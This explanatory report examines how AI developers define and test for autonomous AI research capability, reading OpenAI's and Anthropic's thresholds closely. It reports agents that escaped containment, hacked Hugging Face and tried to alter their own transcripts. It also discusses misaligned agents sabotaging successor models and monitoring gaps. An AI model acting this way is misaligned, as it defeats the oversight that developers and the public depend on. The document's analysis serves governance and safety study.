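# Autonomous AI research as a dangerous capability: the "mid-career research engineer" threshold and how AI developers test for it

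## AI systems that do AI research, and why developers treat this as a danger

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI models: choosing ideas, writing code, running and analysing experiments, and training the models. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code going into the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An agent here is a model that has tools, such as a command line, a code editor and access to a computing cluster, and takes many steps towards a goal.

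Some of the companies that most want AI systems to do AI research also count this among the most dangerous things a model could do. They say so in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous capabilities and commit the developer to a response when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The level of capability that triggers the response is called a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its lower threshold for AI research at a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Judging whether a model has reached this threshold requires knowing what work such an engineer does from day to day.

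### A research engineer's week

A research engineer builds and runs the code, infrastructure and experiments for AI research, while a research scientist mainly chooses the questions and methods. Many people do some of both. The following project is a made-up but typical example.

On Monday an engineer notices a possible problem with a large training run. The run hasn't crashed, but compared with the previous model at the same stage, the new model's error is slightly lower on the training text and slightly higher on held-out text, which the team keeps out of training. The difference could be noise, so she spends half the day comparing it with the variation among earlier runs before deciding that it probably isn't.

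She lists the possible causes. Since the last model, the team has changed the mixture of training data, the learning-rate schedule (which sets how large an adjustment each training step makes) and the code that feeds text to the chips. To separate their effects, she runs ablations, which are small copies of the training run with one change reversed in each. They run overnight, and on Tuesday morning none of them shows the gap, not even the control copy with every change left in. She looks for something that happened only to the large run, rather than reporting the gap as noise, and finds that hardware failures have interrupted it about sixty times. Each time, it restarted from a saved state.

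On Wednesday she deliberately kills and restarts a small run several times, and the gap appears. After a restart, the new code goes back to the beginning of the current data file instead of the place where it stopped, so the model reads some text twice. Repetition lowers the error on training text but teaches the model little that carries over to new text, which explains both symptoms. The fix is four lines long. She spends Thursday checking it, adding a test that will catch the fault if it comes back, and writing a report that estimates how much quality the large run has lost. The scientist who leads the project will decide whether to rewind that run to an earlier saved state and pay for the computing again.

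Most of that week went on noticing a small anomaly, distrusting a clean result and waiting for experiments, and very little on typing code. Current models are uneven at this kind of work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Even a small fault like this one can have large effects, because a new model depends on many steps that must all go right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's staff use agents, notes that failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

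### The six phases of AI R&D

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt to map the whole job. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the US economy by their tasks. O\*NET's entry for computing researchers is too coarse to use here (the first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI wrote a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. One group of tasks, "monitoring runs", covers much of the engineer's Monday, which involves watching training runs in progress, catching problems and fixing them. Epoch AI does not sort the phases by job title, so the last column below follows the division of labour between engineer and scientist described above.

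| Phase | What it covers | In the example | Mostly whose work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Whether to rewind the large run | Scientist |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning the ablations | Scientist for the ideas, engineer for the specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets | The four-line fix and its test | Engineer |
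| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching the run, restarting the small copies | Engineer |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Working out that the restarts matter | Both |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | The report | Both |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A rating of 3 means the AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

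Automation seems to be reaching engineering tasks first. AI researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, rates its team's use of AI higher for running experiments and deployment engineering (level 4) than for designing model architectures and learning algorithms (level 2). OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents wrote in August 2026. These three sources point the same way, but none is strong evidence on its own. The interviews were forecasts, the ratings are one team's opinion of its own work, and a plan takes fewer words than a program, so a small share of the text need not mean a small role.

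### From faster research to lost control

If an agent had found the restart bug on the first day instead of the third, the engineer's uplift on that task would have been large. Uplift means how much more she produces with the model than without it. Acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capability as a whole advances because of AI, would hardly have changed, since the large run would still have taken months and the scientists would still have had to decide what to train next. Developers worry about acceleration, and uplift matters to them here as an early sign of it.

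The reasoning starts from a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement, an idea that goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. Chan, Winter and colleagues break it into two parts: AI systems add to the labour available for AI research, and that labour produces better AI systems, which add still more. Rough estimates of that labour are now possible. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes models that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's, so it describes what might follow from full automation, not the present workforce. Software improvements also speed up the loop, because a better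 model can start work on its successor almost at once, whereas better chips take time to manufacture.

New capabilities could then arrive faster than people can evaluate and oversee them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen the gap by increasing the need for oversight and by making people less able to provide it. Agents produce more code and experiments to check, and if each new model is a bigger jump than the last, each decision to build one carries higher stakes. Meanwhile, people lose the hands-on knowledge that checking requires. If an agent had fixed the restart bug alone, nobody on the team would have learned how the data-loading code behaves, and the next fault in it would be harder for a person to spot.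 Safety research may also lag because its progress is harder to measure than progress in capability, particularly if models hide their misbehaviour.

The same paper lists factors that could narrow the gap. Agents leave logs that are easier to audit than a person's work, they can free people's time for review, and they can do some of the reviewing. Companies already rely heavily on AI reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, that people read about 50 of those, and that human review covers about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. Confidence in the research process therefore depends mainly on confidence in the monitors, which are themselves AI systems. The low rate of human review does not prove that many problems go unseen, since the monitors may be good at choosing the 50 transcripts.

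The final step in this process is that developers lose control of their models. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and no developer has a method that reliably prevents this. A misaligned agent with a researcher's access could tamper with the data used to train the next model, or with the tests meant to find that model's faults. The next model would then be misaligned and more capable, and would build a successor in turn. Testing may not stop this. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

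Nobody has yet documented an agent corrupting its successor in this way, but agents have broken out of the limits set for them. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents in the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to alter their own transcripts. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the incident to illustrate how misaligned systems might bypass containment. They also warn that, even without a misaligned model, a state or company that got far ahead through automated research could become too powerful for the rivals, laws and institutions that now hold it in check.

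OpenAI argues for building such systems despite the danger, because automated research would make advanced AI cheaper for everyone and an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, working on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents. In the same document, it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It is also uncertain whether a loop of AI improving AI would sustain itself. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need computing power that extra agents do not supply, some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest, and a large training run can take three months or more whether a human or an AI starts it. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, accept that the gains so far fall short of what a self-sustaining loop would need, but think newer systems are probably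 getting close. Pistillo and colleagues see a danger even without such a loop, because a misaligned agent deep inside a company's research could do damage at today's pace of progress.

### A risk that begins before release

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first two can harm people directly, as when a model helps a novice make a known pathogen or automates attacks on well-defended computer systems. Any harm from self-improvement would come later and indirectly, for example if faster research produced a dangerous biological or cyber capability before anyone had built the safeguards for it. OpenAI used to include self-improvement in a broader category called Model Autonomy. It separated the two in April 2025, reasoning that a rapid acceleration in capabilities would be hard to track and its harms might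 be impossible to undo.

This danger also requires different safeguards. Against a would-be poisoner, the developer can train the model to refuse, filter its answers and close the account. These measures don't help when the first users are the developer's own research staff, using the model as intended. At the lower of its two thresholds, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outside release, as well as tight security, for biological and cyber capability. For self-improvement, it requires only the security, which mainly guards against theft. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen or escaped model with strong research ability could keep improving itself outside the developer's control, and argues that the main safeguards should be ready by the time agents reach that level.

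Testing a model just before public release may be too late to address the dangers of AI research, because the developer may already have been using the model for that research for months. The timing makes more sense for a model that might help terrorists, who cannot use it before release. In August 2026, Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time. Outsiders see little of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's internal use of its models for AI research or do not specify what it must report. Most public information therefore comes from the companies themselves, which choose when to publish and use their own measures.

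## OpenAI's threshold, read clause by clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first attempt to define which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release or to keep developing. OpenAI put AI research ability in a broader category, "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself, survive outside the company's control and acquire money or computing power. A model reached High autonomy if it could do open-ended, unfamiliar machine-learning tasks in a production codebase (the code a company actually relies on) and those tasks were a significant step towards the model improving itself. OpenAI's example was a change to its shared code that would train a new model to edit code better. A model reached Critical if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with little instruction, escape despite the security measures of the day, or do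 AI research with no human involvement.

This grouping was awkward because a model could reach Critical by being good at copying itself, even if it was a poor researcher. OpenAI split the category in version 2, dated 15 April 2025, which was the framework's first revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It did so partly because it feared a rapid and irreversible acceleration, and partly because it tests research ability with different evaluations from those it uses for survival and replication. It also thought it didn't yet understand those other dangers well enough to set thresholds for them, so it moved them to a list of subjects for further research.

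AI self-improvement met OpenAI's five conditions for a category with thresholds. The risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. By including self-improvement, OpenAI claimed that it could measure this risk.

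| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Open-ended machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Impact equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant |
| Critical, for AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |
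| Response to High | No release until safeguards lower the risk to medium | Tight security |
| Response to Critical | No further development until safeguards lower the risk to high | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |

Version 2 seems to make the High threshold harder to reach than the beta did, and to require less once a model reaches it. An agent that could handle some open-ended tasks in OpenAI's code would arguably have met the beta's definition even if it added little to the company's research as a whole.

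### The High threshold, phrase by phrase

A model meets OpenAI's definition of High if its "impact is equivalent to" that of the extra engineers. It could therefore fail at things any engineer can do and still qualify, if it made up the difference by working faster or running in hundreds of copies. In the earlier example of the restart bug, an agent that watched every training run at once might have caught the anomaly before Monday, even if it could never have explained it. The definition doesn't say how to measure impact. It could mean hours saved, experiments finished or better models at the end, and a gain in one may not bring a similar gain in another. For example, doubling the number of experiments helps much less if they all wait for the same chips. OpenAI also tests a model before deploying it, when the model has had little or no impact yet, so somebody has to predict the impact from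 the tests.

The benefit must also reach "every OpenAI researcher". Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has 1,000 researchers, and 100 of them learn to get the work of ten engineers each out of a new model while the other 900 get nothing. That is 1,000 engineers' worth of work, or an average of one per researcher. The model reaches High if the threshold applies to the average, but not if every researcher must benefit. New tools often spread unevenly, so the choice of reading could determine whether a real model is classified as High. OpenAI also doesn't say who counts as a researcher. If its own research engineers do, the model must provide each of them with an engineer's worth of work too.

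A "mid-career" engineer can take a loosely stated problem ("the new run looks slightly off, find out why") and come back days later with an answer that a researcher can act on. The term excludes beginners, who need a detailed specification, and senior engineers, who set the direction for a team. This reading is the main reason to think that High requires reliable work over several days, because the definition doesn't specify a task length or a success rate. It doesn't specify years of experience either, and AI research is a young field without a standard career ladder, so "mid-career" could plausibly mean four years or twelve.

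"Highly performant" sets a higher standard within that grade and may account for much of the threshold's difficulty. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, or compared with whom. A strong engineer at a leading AI company may be much stronger than one elsewhere. The difference matters for the kind of work described earlier, where a merely adequate engineer might have stopped on Tuesday and reported the anomaly as noise.

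The word "assistant" implies that a researcher picks the question and judges the result, while the model does the work in between. An assistant's value is the work it produces minus the time someone spends directing and checking it. An agent might do 30 hours of useful work a week but need 15 hours of correction from the researcher, while a good human engineer might need two. OpenAI sets no limit on supervision, but an impact test has to count it because those hours come out of the researcher's own work.

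The last phrase, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline", fixes the starting point for the comparison. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, it could improve its tools steadily for years without ever measuring a large gain. Against a fixed baseline the gains add up, so a new model can reach the threshold even if it is only slightly better than its predecessor. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline in biology, where it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

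The 2024 baseline already includes some help from AI tools, though, and it gets harder to use every year. People who joined OpenAI later can't compare their current work with what they did there in 2024, and people who have stopped writing code by hand are poor judges of how long a job would once have taken them. Records of how long projects took in 2024 would be better evidence than memory, but projects change too, and nobody can recreate 2024 conditions to time the new ones.

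### Impact on the company or skill of the model

The definition can be read in two ways. High could describe a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, raising their output as much as an extra engineer for each of them would, or the model's own ability to do an engineer's job as well as a good engineer does.

These can give opposite answers, because a model could have the impact without the skill by doing a large volume of work. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human workday. If each were worth a day of a mid-career engineer's time, the company would be far past one assistant per researcher. But the figure measures effort, which can include failed attempts and work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so it can't show whether the company has passed that level.

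A model could also have the skill without the impact, because OpenAI had restricted access for security reasons or because it cost too much to give to everyone. Of the two cases, skill without impact is the more worrying one to miss for safety, since the impact could follow within days of OpenAI lifting the restriction. A skill test would give warning of this, but a survey of researchers' productivity would not.

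The wording of version 2 fits the impact reading better, but OpenAI's procedure is closer to the skill reading. The company runs automated evaluations on each model that the framework covers, with scores set in advance to indicate when the model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, then weighs the results with any other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on that model's testing, follows this pattern. Its part on self-improvement has a section for the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess High, followed by one for "additional informational assessments". This arrangement makes tests of the model central to the assessment, though it doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI has given up the impact reading.

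OpenAI moves further towards measuring skill in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. In the middle tier, the model's impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks", and one example is reliably completing complex software projects from start to finish. This definition keeps the word "impact" but drops High's references to researchers, an assistant and a 2024 baseline, so it describes one model's skill rather than its effect on an organisation. The tiers also cover deception and evasion of monitoring, so they are not simply a shorter version of High.

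The drift toward skill makes sense because a developer can test skill before anyone uses the model, but the test supports only a limited conclusion. In the same document, OpenAI accepts that some evaluations can help rule out a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. Such evaluations are called rule-out tests. For self-improvement, even ruling out the threshold requires assuming that a model without an engineer's skill cannot have an engineer's impact. That assumption was safe when people used one chatbot at a time, but it is less safe when a researcher can leave dozens of agents running overnight and keep whichever result works.

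### The Critical threshold

Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI gives two signs, and either is enough. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator because it should appear before the effects do. It replaces the engineer assistant in High with a scientist agent. This sign describes skill, but OpenAI doesn't say whether "superhuman" means better than a typical OpenAI scientist, the best one alive, or a whole team. Nor does it say what to conclude about a model that beats everyone at designing experiments but is mediocre at deciding which ones matter.

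The second sign is a lagging indicator, which appears only after research has sped up. The model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives the example of 4 weeks, which implies that the same step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

The new pace must also last for "several months". If that means three months, the company would produce about three model generations before meeting the condition, which would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. If it means six months, the company would produce six or seven, which would have taken 30 months.

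The words "causing" and "generational" make the lagging indicator hard to apply. AI companies buy more chips and hire more people every year, and both speed up research, so to show causation OpenAI would have to separate the model's contribution from that of the added chips and staff. "Generational" is unclear because a large training run can take three months or more, and a 4-week generation could not include a run that long from start to finish. It could still come from further training of an existing model, or from overlapping long runs that finish 4 weeks apart. OpenAI doesn't specify when the clock starts. If overlapping runs take three months each, a generation lasts three months when measured from the start of its own run, but 4 weeks when measured from the end of the previous one.

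### What each level requires

At High, OpenAI requires only tight security because it treats this level as an early warning, when self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. But the framework sets no minimum for that progress, so a company could reach High with tight security in place and its safety research and operations barely started.

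When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, in addition to security controls and safeguards against misuse. The misalignment safeguards include monitoring the model's actions, limiting its permissions and collecting evidence that it follows instructions. OpenAI is concerned that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods could break out of its containment.

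It is odd that self-improvement lacks this requirement. A model that works as a research engineer for every researcher is almost by definition in large-scale internal use, and its work gives it access to the code and data the company will use to build the next model. Two other parts of version 2 reduce the gap. Any model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment, and OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a High model can also act autonomously for long stretches. In practice, cybersecurity ratings reduce the gap further. In August 2026 OpenAI described earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, so the requirement on misalignment already applied to them. It would not apply to a model that was good at research but poor at hacking, though such a model may be unlikely, since both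 depend on the same skill with code.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, judges that the High threshold for self-improvement is not too high, because models below it are not frightening in this respect. This seems reasonable for the dangers of acceleration, but a reasonable threshold doesn't make the response at High adequate. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical.

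For all three categories, that response is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Nobody outside the company has to approve the standard. The first test came in cybersecurity, when OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it already met that standard.

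On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and described the safeguards it required. OpenAI had written in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the announcement still linked to version 2. So the first Critical model led to a costly slowdown but not a complete halt, and OpenAI did not revise the framework before setting the conditions for continuing. A Critical finding in self-improvement could well lead to a similar response, though one difference is that the model might by then be doing much of the work on its own safeguards.

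### Does the Critical line come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, argues that the Critical line comes too late and that nobody can measure it. The line comes too late, according to the post, because a superhuman research scientist is by definition already better than the people who would have to contain it. The lagging indicator is worse, because if research runs at five times the normal speed for six months before anyone acts, the world has already had roughly three years of progress. The exact figure is two and a half years (5 × 6 = 30 months), or 15 months if "several months" means three, which is still a lot of progress to allow before anyone acts.

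OpenAI has some answers to this. Its extra precautions apply to models that it *forecasts* will reach Critical, as well as to those that already have, and the Astra case shows that it will slow down on a suspicion. Either indicator is also enough on its own, so a slow lagging indicator does no harm if the leading one has already been met.

That last answer works only if someone can tell when the leading indicator has been met, which is the subject of the second complaint. OpenAI gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The headings of the GPT-6.2 system card include evaluations for Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity, but mention only High for self-improvement. This may be because a model that falls short of High hardly needs a test for Critical. But without a working test for the leading indicator, OpenAI would have to rely on the lagging one, and most of the complaint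 about lateness would apply again. The post also doesn't mention that research running at four times the 2024 speed would never trigger the lagging indicator, although a year at that pace would bring four years of progress.

The post correctly objects that OpenAI's lagging indicator never defines a generational improvement, gives no way to decide whether two steps are equivalent, and leaves "several months" vague. It also suggests that ordinary measurement uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. Its evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast methods for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) become more efficient. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three.

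This part of the argument is overstated. A fivefold speed-up would turn even the slowest pace in that interval, 14.3 months, into 2.9 months, well below the fastest. With equally good data, a change of that size would be detectable. But OpenAI would have only a few months of data, while Epoch AI could draw on years of models. As the post says, much recent progress also comes from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely. OpenAI's own conditions require self-improvement to be measurable before it can have thresholds, and the Critical threshold doesn't yet clearly meet that requirement.

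The post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends the principle of committing to a number in advance. That principle is sound, because a company under pressure to release a model will find it easier to reinterpret "superhuman" than to reinterpret a measurement. But the proposed threshold would also be hard to measure. Testing for it requires tasks that take people about two months, which are expensive to build and time, and a model that succeeds on half of these neatly defined tasks might not speed up real research.

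The post also complains that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which GPT-5.5's system card listed no outside evaluators. Since then, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) has named METR and three other organisations that will independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessments are useful, but they only partly answer the complaint, because they are different from deciding whether a model has reached High or Critical.

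The other complaint is about a clause that the post calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit what it is doing and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are real limits, especially the public admission, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met most of them. Remaining more protective than the competitor is also not a demanding standard if that competitor is the least careful company in the industry.

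### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In its own post that day, the company promised to "evolve" the framework and called for an approach that went beyond it. The reasons were Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that monitoring had not been running on the model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Any scheme that ties safeguards to capability thresholds has this weakness, because a safeguard won't be in place if the company underestimates the capability that should trigger it.

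No successor to version 2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The November system card for GPT-6.2 still assesses models for High self-improvement, so the mid-career research engineer remains the official threshold. However, OpenAI now goes beyond version 2 by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, whatever the model's self-improvement rating. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI has said that the revised framework will combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. That would supply some of what version 2 omits at High, but OpenAI has not said whether it will change the definitions of High and Critical.

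OpenAI does not claim to have reached Critical. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that "fully autonomous" recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. This is OpenAI's own assessment, and it does not mention either indicator.

OpenAI's latest proposal would use a different kind of measure. According to 24.kg's *OpenAI призывает принять единый стандарт безопасности в сфере ИИ*, Pachocki has called for limits that all developers would promise not to exceed until they could understand and monitor AI to a specified level. The main measure would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a similar proposal from OpenAI's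 chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

A computer can calculate a model's perplexity, whereas no calculation shows whether the model matches a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". But Pachocki accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how well they find a fault in a training run.

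## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others draw the line

OpenAI defines its High threshold by how much a model helps its researchers. Anthropic has defined its thresholds by whose job a model could do and by how fast AI as a whole improves. It changed its definition four times between October 2024 and July 2026. Most of the changes address problems that anyone applying such a threshold would face, such as how to show that a model falls short of it and what to compare the pace of progress with.

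### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. By the following year, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, didn't justify those safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, and added a separate threshold for AI research. A model would cross that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

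"Entry-level" is a lower bar than OpenAI's mid-career engineer, but to "fully automate" the job, a model must do more than assist. In the restart bug example, a junior researcher might have run the ablations, reported that none of them showed the gap, and asked what to try next. A model that did this dependably could count as entry-level even though it would never have found the fault. But a model that needed a person to step in on one task in ten would not have fully automated the job, even if it had found the fault. "Remote-only" presumably excludes whatever a researcher does in person.

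Anthropic quantified the acceleration alternative using effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. The threshold was a one-year increase, observed or projected, equal to two average years of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold in one year. Anthropic applied this test to the most capable model in the world, regardless of who had built it. The headline wording required a model to cause the acceleration, but the number measured only growth, so a rival's enormous purchase of chips could in principle have met the threshold.

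Anthropic didn't expect to test for either alternative straight away. It planned to rely on the checkpoint, a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do those tasks surely couldn't replace a researcher, so the checkpoint could rule out that capability, but only until models passed it.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and add more safeguards.

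### Two thresholds in 2025

The 2024 policy set the same requirements for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and one that could double the pace of a whole field. The second is a much greater capability, and Anthropic already expected it to need stronger security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) separated the two into AI R&D-4, for the entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration.

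At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required its ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. Anthropic also required an affirmative case, a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, it expected another affirmative case and required at least ASL-4 security, designed to withstand state-backed attackers.

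The requirement for an affirmative case made AI R&D-4 more demanding than OpenAI's High, which calls only for security. Anthropic gave a reason for not relying on security alone in May 2025, when it narrowed ASL-3 so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recalls in its changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 comes from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, and generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the model. If that is right, OpenAI's response at High is a poor one for a model that does research engineering, because it guards mainly against theft, the lesser danger.

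The definition of AI R&D-4 was hard to apply. The 2024 policy had said that Anthropic would assess the entry-level criterion by performance on representative tasks, but version 2.1 dropped that phrase without replacing it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as if part of the AI R&D-4 obligation already applied.

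### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced AI R&D-4 with a single threshold for research, "Automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, because current models are likely to be strongest there, the field is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could lead to the other dangers anyway.

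Under the working definition in version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. AI R&D-5 was similar, but it measured progress in effective compute and set the threshold at a 1,000-fold increase. It was also based on what Anthropic had observed or projected in the world, whereas the new definition depends on what a model could do.

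AI R&D-4's main purpose survived in another part of the policy, although the timing invites a sceptic to see a company dropping a threshold just as it became unable to show that its models were below it. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic undertakes to describe these systems' capabilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. The argument about misalignment therefore no longer depends on whether a model equals a junior researcher. This makes sense because a less capable agent could do more damage than a more capable one if it had wider access.

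The change still left no research-skill threshold between today's models and a doubling of AI progress. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, but it had added none by version 3.4.

The burden of proof also changed. Under older versions of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show otherwise. Since version 3.0, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, so an unclear case no longer has to lead to stronger safeguards.

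Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite has more to do with competitors than with measurement. Its earlier policies committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, those companies would determine the pace of AI development and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. The earlier commitment was not absolute either, since in 2024 Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

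### Doubling compared with what?

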